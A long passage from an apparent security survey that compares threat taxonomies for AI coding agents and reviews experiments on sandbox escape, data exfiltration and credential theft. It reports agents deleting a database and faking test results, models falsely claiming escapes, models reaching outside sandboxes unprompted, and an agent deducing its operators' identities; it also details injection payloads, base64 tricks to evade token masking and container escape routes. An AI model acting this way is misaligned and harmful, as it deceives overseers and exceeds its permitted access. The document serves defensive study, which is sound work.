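OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, at the same time. The list comes from the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), and its entries are goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-led the work, describes each entry with an example in *Agentic Security*.

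| Class | Place in the 17 threats | Place in the Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | None; T11 and T3 are closest | No entry of its own; an example under ASI05 |
| Data exfiltration | Scattered over T2, T3, T6, T11 and T13 | Scattered over ASI01, ASI02 and ASI04 |
| Credential theft | Partly T9, with an example under T11 | Mostly ASI03 |
| Resource exhaustion | T4, with further examples under T6, T13 and T14 | No entry of its own |
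| Backdoor insertion | Scattered over T1, T11, T13 and T17 | No entry of its own; ASI04 and ASI06 are closest |

None of the five classes has its own entry in the Top 10, though sandbox escape appears in the example for ASI05. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, visited a web page controlled by an attacker and ran the attacker's code inside a container. The code then escaped to the host through configuration mistakes. The heading "unexpected code execution" describes the middle step, in which the agent ran the code. The same heading would apply if the code had stayed in the container and done much less damage.

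ASI03 comes closest to credential theft. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access. In Sotiropoulos's example, a powerful token for a code-hosting service passes from one agent to another with fewer privileges, and an attacker gets the second agent to make a private repository public. The attacker uses the token but never sees it, so under the definitions of the five classes this is data exfiltration rather than credential theft.

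Resource exhaustion, the only class with its own threat in the longer guide, has no entry of its own in the shorter agentic list. OWASP lists it as Unbounded Consumption in a separate top ten for language-model applications. A team that checked its coding agent against the agentic list alone might not think to test for runaway costs.

OWASP updated the threat guide to match the Top 10, but the two still classify some cases differently. For example, an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q coding agent. The threat guide classifies this as supply-chain compromise, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) uses it to illustrate tool misuse. Both labels are reasonable, since the first describes how the prompt got in and the second what it instructed the agent to do.

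In the other case, which is harder to defend, Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify this as a rogue agent, while the threat guide again lists it under supply-chain compromise. The guide attributes the accident to poor separation of test and production systems, tools that ran outside a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. Nobody had tampered with a component, so "supply chain" is a poor description. If one organisation can place the same incident in two unrelated categories in the same month, statistics from different companies that use these labels may not be comparable.

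### The broader taxonomies from NIST and Microsoft

The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, covers attacks on machine learning in general and devotes only a small part to agents. It draws mainly on published research. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, and describes attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, the goals are to make the system unavailable, violate its integrity, compromise privacy, or get it to do something its owner forbids.

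This arrangement separates techniques from goals, which OWASP's lists often fail to do. In NIST's scheme, indirect prompt injection is a technique that an attacker can use for several goals. But the goals are too broad to guide a response. A leaked customer list and a stolen key both count as compromised privacy, and no class covers sandbox escape. NIST also uses "backdoor" only for a model that someone has poisoned so that a certain input triggers behaviour the attacker chose, so a hidden command in a developer's startup file would not qualify. OWASP's guide of December 2025 still refers readers to NIST's 2023 edition.

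Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failures in agents in April 2025. The team collected failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, discussed them with colleagues across the company and interviewed outside practitioners. It divides failures into security and safety failures, and separately into those that are new with agents and those already known from other AI systems. The known security failures include resource exhaustion and insufficient isolation, which roughly correspond to two of the five classes, although insufficient isolation is a condition that makes an escape possible rather than the escape itself. The taxonomy has no entry for data exfiltration.

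The starting point probably explains the difference from OWASP's guide. A team that tests working agents will find missing limits and weak sandboxes, whereas someone who reasons from a diagram may take the sandbox for granted.

### How much expert agreement can show

According to OWASP (2025), the Top 10 took more than a year to produce and drew on over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. Sotiropoulos lists Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among the participants in the public consultation.

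Wide review is good at finding omissions. If a catalogue leaves out a threat that many security teams worry about, one of its many reviewers will probably notice, although the missing sandbox escape shows that some gaps survive. Review also tests whether the terms make sense to the people who will use them. A single researcher would struggle to do either as well.

The catalogues share contributors and material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, sits on OWASP's review board, as do Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's red team. The threat guide draws on work by NIST, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to the guide. The presence of prompt injection in all three is therefore not the result of independent discoveries. Many contributors also work for companies that sell protection against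 the listed threats, which doesn't make the list wrong but gives them a reason to prefer more entries and more alarming ones. One endorsement in the press release also promotes the endorser's own product.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the entries are "not theoretical risks", and they name a case for six of the ten. They illustrate the other four (identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of trust) with scenarios that mention no actual incident. At least one of the six cases, the Auto-GPT escape, was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security, not a criminal attack. A demonstration proves that an attack can work, which is a good reason to list it, but it doesn't show how worried a company should be.

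Estimating how frequent attacks are requires knowing both how many happened and how many opportunities there were. Suppose the experts on a panel know of ten coding agents that attackers hijacked last year. The rate was one in 100,000 if developers ran a million sessions with such agents, but one in 100 if they ran a thousand. The panel would know of the same ten cases either way and might well write the same list. Estimating harm also requires knowing the loss per attack, since ten hijackings that each waste an hour of work may matter less than one deleted database. OWASP's launch announcements give none of these figures for any entry. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and a 2026 OWASP list that gives weight to recorded incidents come closer to supplying them.

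### Two reviews of the research

For their literature review, Maloyan and Namiot searched four collections of research for terms such as "prompt injection", "tool poisoning" and "coding assistant attack", and kept 78 of the 183 results. Each paper had to deal with a language-model system that uses tools or outside data, and present a new attack, a defence or an evaluation. Preprints were eligible, so some of the 78 may not have been peer reviewed.

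Each of the review's three dimensions has three main values:

- **Delivery:** the attacker types the instruction directly, plants it in outside content, or exploits a protocol such as MCP.
- **Modality:** the attack takes the form of ordinary text, of code whose meaning misleads the model, or of images, sound or video.
- **Propagation:** the attack happens once, persists, or spreads by itself to other repositories, packages or agents.

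The scheme gives each attack a value on every dimension, so it can distinguish a one-off request in a bug report from one that spreads through pull requests. A single number from OWASP's lists cannot capture this difference. The dimensions don't cover harm, so the review separately lists five attacker objectives: data exfiltration, code injection, privilege escalation, denial of service and persistence.

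The objectives match the five classes more closely than anything in OWASP's lists does, but they group attacks differently. Credentials count as one kind of data to exfiltrate. Backdoors in product code fall under code injection, while those in settings or startup files fall under persistence. This split is useful because the two kinds threaten different people and need different repairs. Denial of service awkwardly combines consuming resources with corrupting a project, which is a loss of integrity. Persistence is also both an objective and a value on the propagation dimension, so an analyst has to record it twice or choose between them.

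Besides giving conflicting totals of 42 and 31 attack techniques, the review reports 18 defences in its abstract but 12 in its introduction. Its taxonomy lists 18 ways to deliver an attack, nine forms and six kinds of persistence or spread, which add up to 33 and match neither total for techniques. The abstract dates the studies from 2021 to 2026, although the search covered only January 2024 to December 2025. These errors may come from revisions and don't undermine the categories, but the figure of 42 techniques is not a reliable count.

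Two percentages in Maloyan and Namiot's paper are more misleading. They report that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but they compare five platforms by name, and 73% is not a possible share of five. They also state that they ran no replication experiments, so it is unclear who tested what. The second figure, 85%, is given in the abstract as a success rate for attacks that adapt to the defence, and later as the share of attack types that compromised at least one platform. That share counts an attack type in full even if it worked on only one platform, so it is a poor guide to the chance that a given attempt will succeed.

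Rashidi searched for different words, including "sandbox", "access control" and "capability", and excluded papers on defending against prompt injection if they dealt only with text. He checked each paper's title, authors and claimed contribution against its abstract page. He found that a search summary had credited one paper with figures that its abstract did not contain, and that two titles belonged to the same work, which he then counted once.

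Most of his 17 categories describe a defence or a way of testing one. The largest are access control and benchmarks of escape and other adversarial behaviour, with six papers each, followed by isolation with five and MCP security with four. The other 13 have one or two papers each. A reader can quickly find research on a particular kind of protection, such as network egress control (one paper). But a reader interested in exfiltration has to guess that egress control is the relevant heading, and there is no heading for resource exhaustion or backdoors. The category on credentials covers how to give an agent limited access safely and how to trace whose authority it is using, rather than credential theft.

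Rashidi also sorts the papers by the underlying defect they address, which is more useful for describing attacks. He identifies four root causes. Models receive instructions and untrusted content as the same kind of input. Systems check something, such as a plugin, once and then trust it indefinitely. Permissions settle whether an action is allowed in general, but not whether the user wants it now. Researchers test defences against attacks they invented themselves. The fourth explains why a defence might work less well in practice than in tests, but it is a problem with research, not a cause of attacks. The other three could go straight into the mechanism field of an incident record.

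In his table, six of the 17 categories address two root causes, eight address one and three address none, though he later says that nine address more than one. Isolation is among the three that address none, which makes sense because a sandbox limits the damage whatever the cause.

The number of papers in a category is not a reliable sign of how important a threat is, because it depends on what each review searched for and how it defined its categories. Benchmarks of escape and adversarial behaviour make up six of Rashidi's 39 papers, or 15%. In the earlier review by Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape together made up 4.7% of 85 papers. Rashidi's share is about three times as large because he searched for "sandbox" and included tests of whether an agent will agree to run risky code, which involve no escape.

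Paper counts also depend on what is easy to study. A researcher needs only a model and a few files to test a planted sentence, but needs whole machines with realistic flaws to test an escape. Attacks that companies keep quiet about never enter the literature, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge. Still, if a careful search finds only one paper on a kind of defence, a buyer who relies on that defence has little published evidence to go on.

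### The same attack in each scheme

The poisoned issue report from the web shop is a fair test because it combines several effects. A stranger hid a request in the report. The agent followed it, published the developer's token in a pull request, and used a gap in the sandbox to write a hidden command into a startup file.

| Scheme | Where the attack goes | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
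| OWASP's 17 threats | T6 for the changed goal, T2 for publishing the token, T11 for the hidden command | The escape from the sandbox |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, ASI02, ASI03 and ASI05 | Whether the attacker obtained the token or only used it |
| NIST's taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy and integrity as goals | The escape, and the difference between a key and other data |
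| Microsoft's taxonomy | Injection through outside content, and insufficient isolation | The stolen token |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Indirect delivery, text, persistent; objectives are data exfiltration, privilege escalation and persistence | That the stolen data was a working key |
| Rashidi | No category, since they classify papers; two of the root causes apply | All of the effects |

Maloyan and Namiot's scheme preserves the most detail, because it allows several labels and keeps the attack route separate from the objectives. A response team could tell from those labels that data had left and that something remained on the machine, but not that the data included a token that needed to be cancelled. Either OWASP list would help the team decide which parts of the agent to redesign, but would give it little guidance on its immediate response.

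Sources disagree in the same way about real flaws. CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, let a planted instruction make the agent switch off its own approval prompts. Maloyan and Namiot label it privilege escalation, while Rashidi calls it command injection. These labels are compatible, because the first describes what the attacker gained and the second describes the type of programming mistake. But a database with one column for "type" would store them as two different kinds of attack. Under the five classes, the changed setting is a backdoor, because it sits in the configuration and lets later instructions run without the developer's approval.

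The ranking is reversed for a malicious software package. Suppose the agent installs a library whose installation script sends the developer's keys to a stranger, and the package contains no text aimed at the model. OWASP's lists cover this attack well, under T17 and ASI04. Maloyan and Namiot's data exfiltration objective also fits, but their three dimensions describe prompt injections, and this attack doesn't use one. With their taxonomy, the team at the web shop would have to describe the entry route in its own words.

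## Experiments on sandbox escape

Expert catalogues cover sandbox escape only briefly, but it is probably the easiest of the five classes to test. A researcher can put a secret file outside the sandbox and check whether the agent returns its contents. The main public benchmark does this with containers, which share the host's kernel.

### Where a container can fail

A container depends on several layers of software, and a mistake in any of them can let code escape. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) built 18 test tasks across three layers taken from a survey of container security.

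| Layer | What it does | Loose settings tested | Software flaws tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Starts and manages containers, often on many machines; Kubernetes is an example | 1: an account that can create new containers with more power | 3, including one in a tool that copies files out of containers |
| Runtime | Creates each container and sets its limits; Docker is an example | 6, including a container that can control Docker itself and one that can write to a host folder | 2, including a 2024 flaw called Leaky Vessels that left a host folder within reach |
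| Kernel | Controls files, memory and processes for every container on the machine | 1: a container that can see the host's running processes | 5, including Dirty COW, a 2016 flaw that let programs change read-only files |

Marchand and colleagues omit the survey's other two layers, applications and hardware, because application flaws depend on which programs a container runs and hardware attacks need special equipment.

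A misconfiguration is a setting that gives the container too much access, even though all the software works as designed. Getting out this way still counts as a sandbox escape if the owner meant the container to hold the agent. A software flaw is a programming mistake, and it can let code out even if the owner chose every setting carefully. The owner can correct a setting immediately but has to install a patch to remove a flaw, and a patch may not exist yet. Some escapes need both. For example, one of the kernel flaws can be used only from a container with permission to send raw network packets.

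### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024), an earlier set of tests, included requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs code written by the model. Some were requests to break out of the interpreter's container. Meta's researchers graded whether the model complied, which measures willingness more than ability. SandboxEval, which Rashidi includes in his review, instead tests the environment by checking whether untrusted code in a test framework can leak data, change files or reach the network.

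Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench to measure successful escapes. The benchmark runs each container inside a virtual machine. A model that escapes the container reaches the virtual machine, where the researchers have placed a file containing a line of text called a flag, but the model is still separated from the real host.

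The model gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights, and a second tool for submitting the flag. It has network access but no search tool. The prompt states that the model is helping an ethical security company, that it is in a container and should escape, and where the flag is, but does not identify the weakness. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of the flag.

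DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. Relying on the models' own reports would have greatly overstated how often they escaped.

A security expert rated the difficulty of the 18 tasks from 1 (an obvious misconfiguration that a specialist could exploit in under ten minutes) to 5 (kernel exploits and other complex attacks that would take one to two hours). Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can handle ordered ratings and more than two raters, was 0.82. Each pair of experts gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the tasks, but they never differed by more than two levels.

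In the first round, Marchand and colleagues tested nine models. They planned 810 runs, five per model on each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, and obtained 803.

### Results for the first models and their successors

According to the paper's main text, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and neither succeeded at the two hardest levels. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%. The paper's full results differ slightly, with success rates of 49% for GPT-5 and 52% for Opus 4.5, and two successful Opus runs at level 5. Both runs were on a task for which Opus had found an unintended, easier route during development, which may explain the discrepancy.

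Marchand and colleagues later added newer models and gave them 100 million tokens per run. The table uses the full results as percentages of runs.

| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 41 | 41 | 69 | 71 | 66 | 86 |
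| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 14 | 33 | 47 | 47 | 87 |
| All | 18 | 49 | 52 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 84 |
| Tokens per run | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |

The update also says that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of "samples", the paper's word for runs. This matches neither per-run figure, but Opus solved 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once, so the figure almost certainly counts tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on that measure. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. By comparison, scores on Cybench, an older set of security challenges, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

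Grouping the runs by cause helps a defender more than grouping them by difficulty. GPT-5 escaped in 39 of 40 runs with a loose setting but in only 5 of 49 with a software flaw. Opus 4.5 escaped in all 38 of its completed runs with a loose setting and in 6 of 46 with a flaw. Correct settings would have prevented nearly 90% of these two models' escapes. Mythos Preview escaped in 39 of 40 runs with a loose setting and in 37 of 50 with a flaw, so patching matters about as much as configuration against a model like that. All ten flaws were public by 2024, so an up-to-date host should not have them.

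The 18 tasks are not a sample of the sandboxes that companies use, so a 50% success rate does not mean that half of all containers would fail. A benchmark with more easy tasks would have produced a higher rate. Results for single tasks are also imprecise with only five runs. If a model fails all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends from 0 to 43%.

A failed task is also weak evidence that a model cannot exploit a given flaw. Opus 4.5 failed all five runs of the task built around Dirty COW, yet it used Dirty COW as an unintended route on the level 5 task, because the same old kernel happened to contain it. During development, models found three other shortcuts. Two involved logging in to the virtual machine with a default password or a publicly known key, so the researchers had misconfigured their outer layer too.

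### Runs that broke the sandbox

Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. The other newer models also crashed their sandboxes in 47% to 65% of their failed runs. Marchand and colleagues attribute the crashes to the models' own exploits, which can leave an agent unable to run further commands. They count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent.

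The crashes make it hard to tell what limits the best models. Mythos Preview did much worse at level 4 than at level 5. The levels are the experts' estimates of how hard the tasks would be for a human specialist, so they need not match the difficulty for a model. Both level 4 tasks run in Kubernetes, and every failure by Mythos Preview involved a crash, so its low score at that level may reflect how easily those set-ups break.

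A failed escape attempt can still do damage. In the long runs, 75 failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox, and in 18 of those the virtual machine had also stopped responding. The virtual machine stood in for the host, so a similar crash on a shared server could interrupt other people's work. An incident record for such a crash should list a loss of availability, even though no code escaped.

### What a larger token budget means for a defender

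In the first round, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate, averaged over many tasks, by roughly the same number of percentage points. On some tasks, however, a model may fail at every small budget and then succeed once it has enough tokens to complete the necessary steps.

A defender who gives an agent 100,000 tokens to escape a sandbox and sees no escape has learned little about whether an agent with 2.5 million tokens could escape. Many of the runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a lot of them. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.2, a single attempt fails 80% of the time, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time.

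Capping session length would do most to prevent escapes on tasks that require a long sequence of steps. On other tasks, successful runs varied widely in length, which suggests that many short attempts might work as well as one long one, so a defender would need to limit restarts as well as tokens. Monitoring also has to be quick, because most successful runs contained fewer than 25 messages.

Marchand and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model what the weakness was. Below about 100,000 tokens, this hint made both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 much faster, so finding the weakness seems to take much of the early effort. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Keeping a sandbox's weaknesses secret might therefore delay an agent, but it would be a poor substitute for fixing them.

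Some of the newer models' advantage over GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may come from their larger budgets, which gave them 40 times as many tokens per run. On the hardest tasks, the newer models' success levelled off, but crashes caused much of that.

### Whether a model escapes without being told to

SandboxEscapeBench is meant to measure a model's ability to escape when told to, but unwillingness can also lower the scores. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs, while Opus 4.5 never gave up early. About 46% of all GPT-5.2 runs also contained language that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Its score is probably better read as a minimum estimate of its ability.

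Anthropic has tested the opposite case, in which a model has an easy way out but no instruction to take it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox, such as a file or credential, would help with the task. The 26 sandboxes include containers, gVisor and virtual machines, all inside a hardened outer sandbox, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

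*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes an evaluation that distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would permit, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Faisal reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside 21% to 32% of the time in more than 1,700 scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5.

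Faisal also cites a separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them. The newer models did so much less often: Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These rates count different steps. An agent has already escaped by the time it uses anything it finds, so the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is too narrow to be its escape rate. The 21% to 32% is closer but too broad, because according to 杨 it includes failed attempts to reach outside.

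Small changes to the instructions could greatly change these rates. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Describing the sandbox and stating six rules about its limits made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside.

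Siren has no attacker, and rules in a prompt may help much less if someone has planted text telling the agent to ignore them. SandboxEscapeBench more closely resembles what happens after a successful prompt injection, because the agent is already pursuing the attacker's goal, but it doesn't test the injection. To estimate the risk from a poisoned bug report, a defender would need to know how often the injection works and how often the agent then escapes.

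Low rates in such tests may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a different Anthropic evaluation, a broad audit of behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure cannot be used to correct the sandbox results, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a model would behave as well in ordinary use.

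### Beyond planted flaws

According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in the first round used a vulnerability that was already public, as expected, because the researchers had built each task around a known weakness. The result shows that models can recognise and exploit known weaknesses, but it is not evidence that they are unable to find new ones. A model may also remember parts of a published exploit from its training. AISI reduces this problem in its own tests by using a private set of tasks.

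In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Misconfiguration has also caused real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had given the models access.

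Other features of SandboxEscapeBench could make its results higher or lower than they would be in real use. Nobody monitors the container or tries to stop the model, and the model has no need to hide. A company with working alarms might catch an agent before it escaped. But the benchmark's agent is simple, with no long-term memory or web search, and an attacker could give it better tools. The benchmark also leaves out some ways of crossing the boundary, such as planting a file that a developer's editor later runs.

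A flag outside the container also does not detect what an agent can learn without leaving. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, it identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. SandboxEscapeBench would record such a run as a failed escape. If the agent could also send messages to an outsider, it could exfiltrate this information without escaping.

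## Experiments on data exfiltration and credential theft

Because exfiltration doesn't require escaping the sandbox, experiments on it usually give the agent ordinary permissions and test whether an attacker can misuse them through planted text or a malicious tool. Success rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, but the studies use different models and attacks, and they also define success differently.

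### Finding, reading, encoding and sending

Exfiltration has four stages: the agent finds the data, reads it, encodes it (changes its form so it can be sent or avoid notice) and sends it somewhere the attacker can collect it. Some attacks skip a stage. An attacker who knows where a program keeps its keys doesn't need the agent to search for them, and plain text may not need encoding.

In July 2026 someone tried to steal an access token through the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue report that looked like an ordinary bug report on GitHub's website but had a hidden comment in its raw text. The comment was addressed to the project's own AI agent, which looks for duplicate reports, and told it to copy the token into a shared variable. The attacker knew the token's standard name, so the agent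 did not have to search for it. The comment also told the agent to encode the token in base64, a common way of writing data in ordinary characters, which would have stopped GitHub from recognising the token and masking it in logs. The variable's name resembled the agent's usual output, so a later step might print or post the token, leaking it without the agent having to contact an outside server.

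Data can leave through four main channels:

| Channel | How the data leaves | Normal work it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct network request | A command or program sends the data to an outside address | Downloading a library, though the address is often unfamiliar |
| Tool argument | The agent puts the data in a field of a tool call, and whoever runs the tool receives it | Any other tool call |
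| Repository content | The agent puts the data in a commit, comment or pull request that outsiders can read | Submitting a bug fix |
| Link or image | The agent's reply contains a web address with the data inside it, and the interface sends that address to a server when it loads the image or link | Showing a diagram or citing a page |

A direct request is the easiest to block, because the agent seldom has a good reason to contact the attacker's server. The other three can use connections the owner has already approved, so a defender has to judge the content instead of the destination. Maloyan and Namiot describe a tool whose description includes an instruction to put the contents of a credential file in a "metadata" field. They also describe Log-To-Leak, an attack that gets an agent to record private information with a logging tool, which a well-behaved agent might call anyway. With images,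 the developer's interface makes the request, so network limits on the agent's commands may not apply.

Checking each message separately may not be enough either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, studied agents that answer questions about company databases. They point out that several legitimate queries can together reveal sensitive information that no single query would.

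### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents AIShellJack, a test framework in which the attacker's text arrives in a coding-rule file. Developers use these files to tell an agent about a project's style and structure, and often download them from public collections. The framework includes 314 payloads (planted instructions, each with an intended command) that cover 70 techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Liu, Zhao and colleagues took the commands from an open library that companies use to test their security monitoring, and reworded the descriptions to remove terms such as "adversary" that might have alerted the model.

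The team tested two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and let both run commands without asking for approval. In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, the payloads succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of runs, depending on which of five codebases the agent was working on. The team also tested two specific models on one of the codebases, and both were easier to attack in Cursor than in Copilot. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1% of the payloads succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 75% succeeded in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot.

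ATT&CK groups techniques into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. These are the results for Cursor's Auto mode on the tactics most relevant here:

| Tactic | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (learning about the machine) | 255 of 280 | 91.1% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 77 of 100 | 77.0% |
| Credential access | 133 of 195 | 68.2% |
| Persistence (keeping access) | 116 of 185 | 62.7% |
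| Exfiltration | 25 of 45 | 55.6% |

Attacks succeeded less often at sending data than at finding or gathering it. Models may be more likely to refuse to send data, but the table does not show how the same attacks fared at each stage. The exfiltration figure comes from only nine payloads, each run once per codebase, and the number that succeeded ranged from two on one codebase to seven on each of two others.

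Data exfiltration had the lowest success rate of AIShellJack's 11 tactics, at 55.6%, and persistence the second lowest, at 62.7%. These figures apply only to Cursor's Auto mode. Maloyan and Namiot's review wrongly lists exfiltration as the most successful kind of attack, at 84%, and persistence as the least successful, at 41%. The 84% is Cursor's overall rate on the codebase where it was most vulnerable, and the 41% is Copilot's overall rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article by the AIShellJack team, gives 41% to 84% as the range across all 314 payloads.

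Liu and colleagues counted a run as successful if the editor executed a command that matched the payload's intent, whether or not it finished the job, so the 55.6% does not measure how often data reached an attacker. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 339 runs by hand and found that the automatic classification was right in 99.1% of them and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. But the intended action could fall short of stealing data. One credential-access payload asked the editor to search for cloud keys. Cursor searched the disk, narrowed the search to the home directories and listed the contents of a folder where such keys are usually stored. That counted as a success, although listing a folder does not reveal a key.

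The rates also depend on automatic approval, which many developers turn on, and an approval prompt might have stopped some of these commands. To see whether blocking direct commands would be enough, the team changed the payloads so that the agent would write the harmful action into a program file instead. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained recognisable parts of the attack, which would run when the developer next ran the program.

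### Tools with hidden behaviour

A malicious tool can search for keys with its own code, so the attack only requires the agent to call the tool. MalTool, a study of such tools by Hu and colleagues, defines 13 malicious behaviours and sorts them by the security property they damage.

| Property | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's prompt and the agent's record of actions to an outsider; saving them in a local file for later; sending local files to an outsider; searching for credentials; using credentials without permission |
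| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an outside program |
| Availability | Occupying the processor; occupying the graphics processor; delaying a response; encrypting files |

The researchers had language models write the tools. After each attempt, a program ran the new tool with fake data, checked whether it had the intended effect and compared its structure with earlier tools. If the tool failed or was too similar to an earlier one, the model tried again. The process produced 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. The team then inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public directories, aiming to leave their normal functions intact. The team ran a sample of 130 by hand, and both the normal and malicious functions worked every time.

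All 1,300 tools also worked on new test cases, though this is less surprising given that the process had already discarded the failures. Without the checking program, 16% of one model's credential-searching tools worked, compared with 92% of another's. With it, an attacker could use either model. The original versions of these models, with their safety training intact, also produced the tools. Commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did too, at a cost of one to four cents per working tool.

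Hu and colleagues then tested six scanners. VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus programs, missed every standalone tool. Bandit looks for insecure patterns in Python code, and Cisco's MCP Scanner uses a language model to examine agent tools. In the last column, a tool counts as missed only if all six scanners missed it.

| Behaviour | Missed by Bandit | Missed by Cisco | Missed by all six |
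|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and actions | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Saving them in a local file | 78% | 99% | 67% |
| Sending local files | 65% | 7% | 4% |
| Credential harvesting | 11% | 97% | 8% |
| Credential abuse | 15% | 1% | 0% |

Cisco's scanner caught nearly all the tools that contacted another computer but missed nearly all those that only read or saved data. This is a practical reason to separate credential harvesting from credential abuse. If a test combined the two, the scanner would miss about half of the tools, and that average would hide how rarely it caught harvesting. The gap narrowed when the malicious code was inside real tools, where the scanner missed 90% of harvesting and 52% of abuse.

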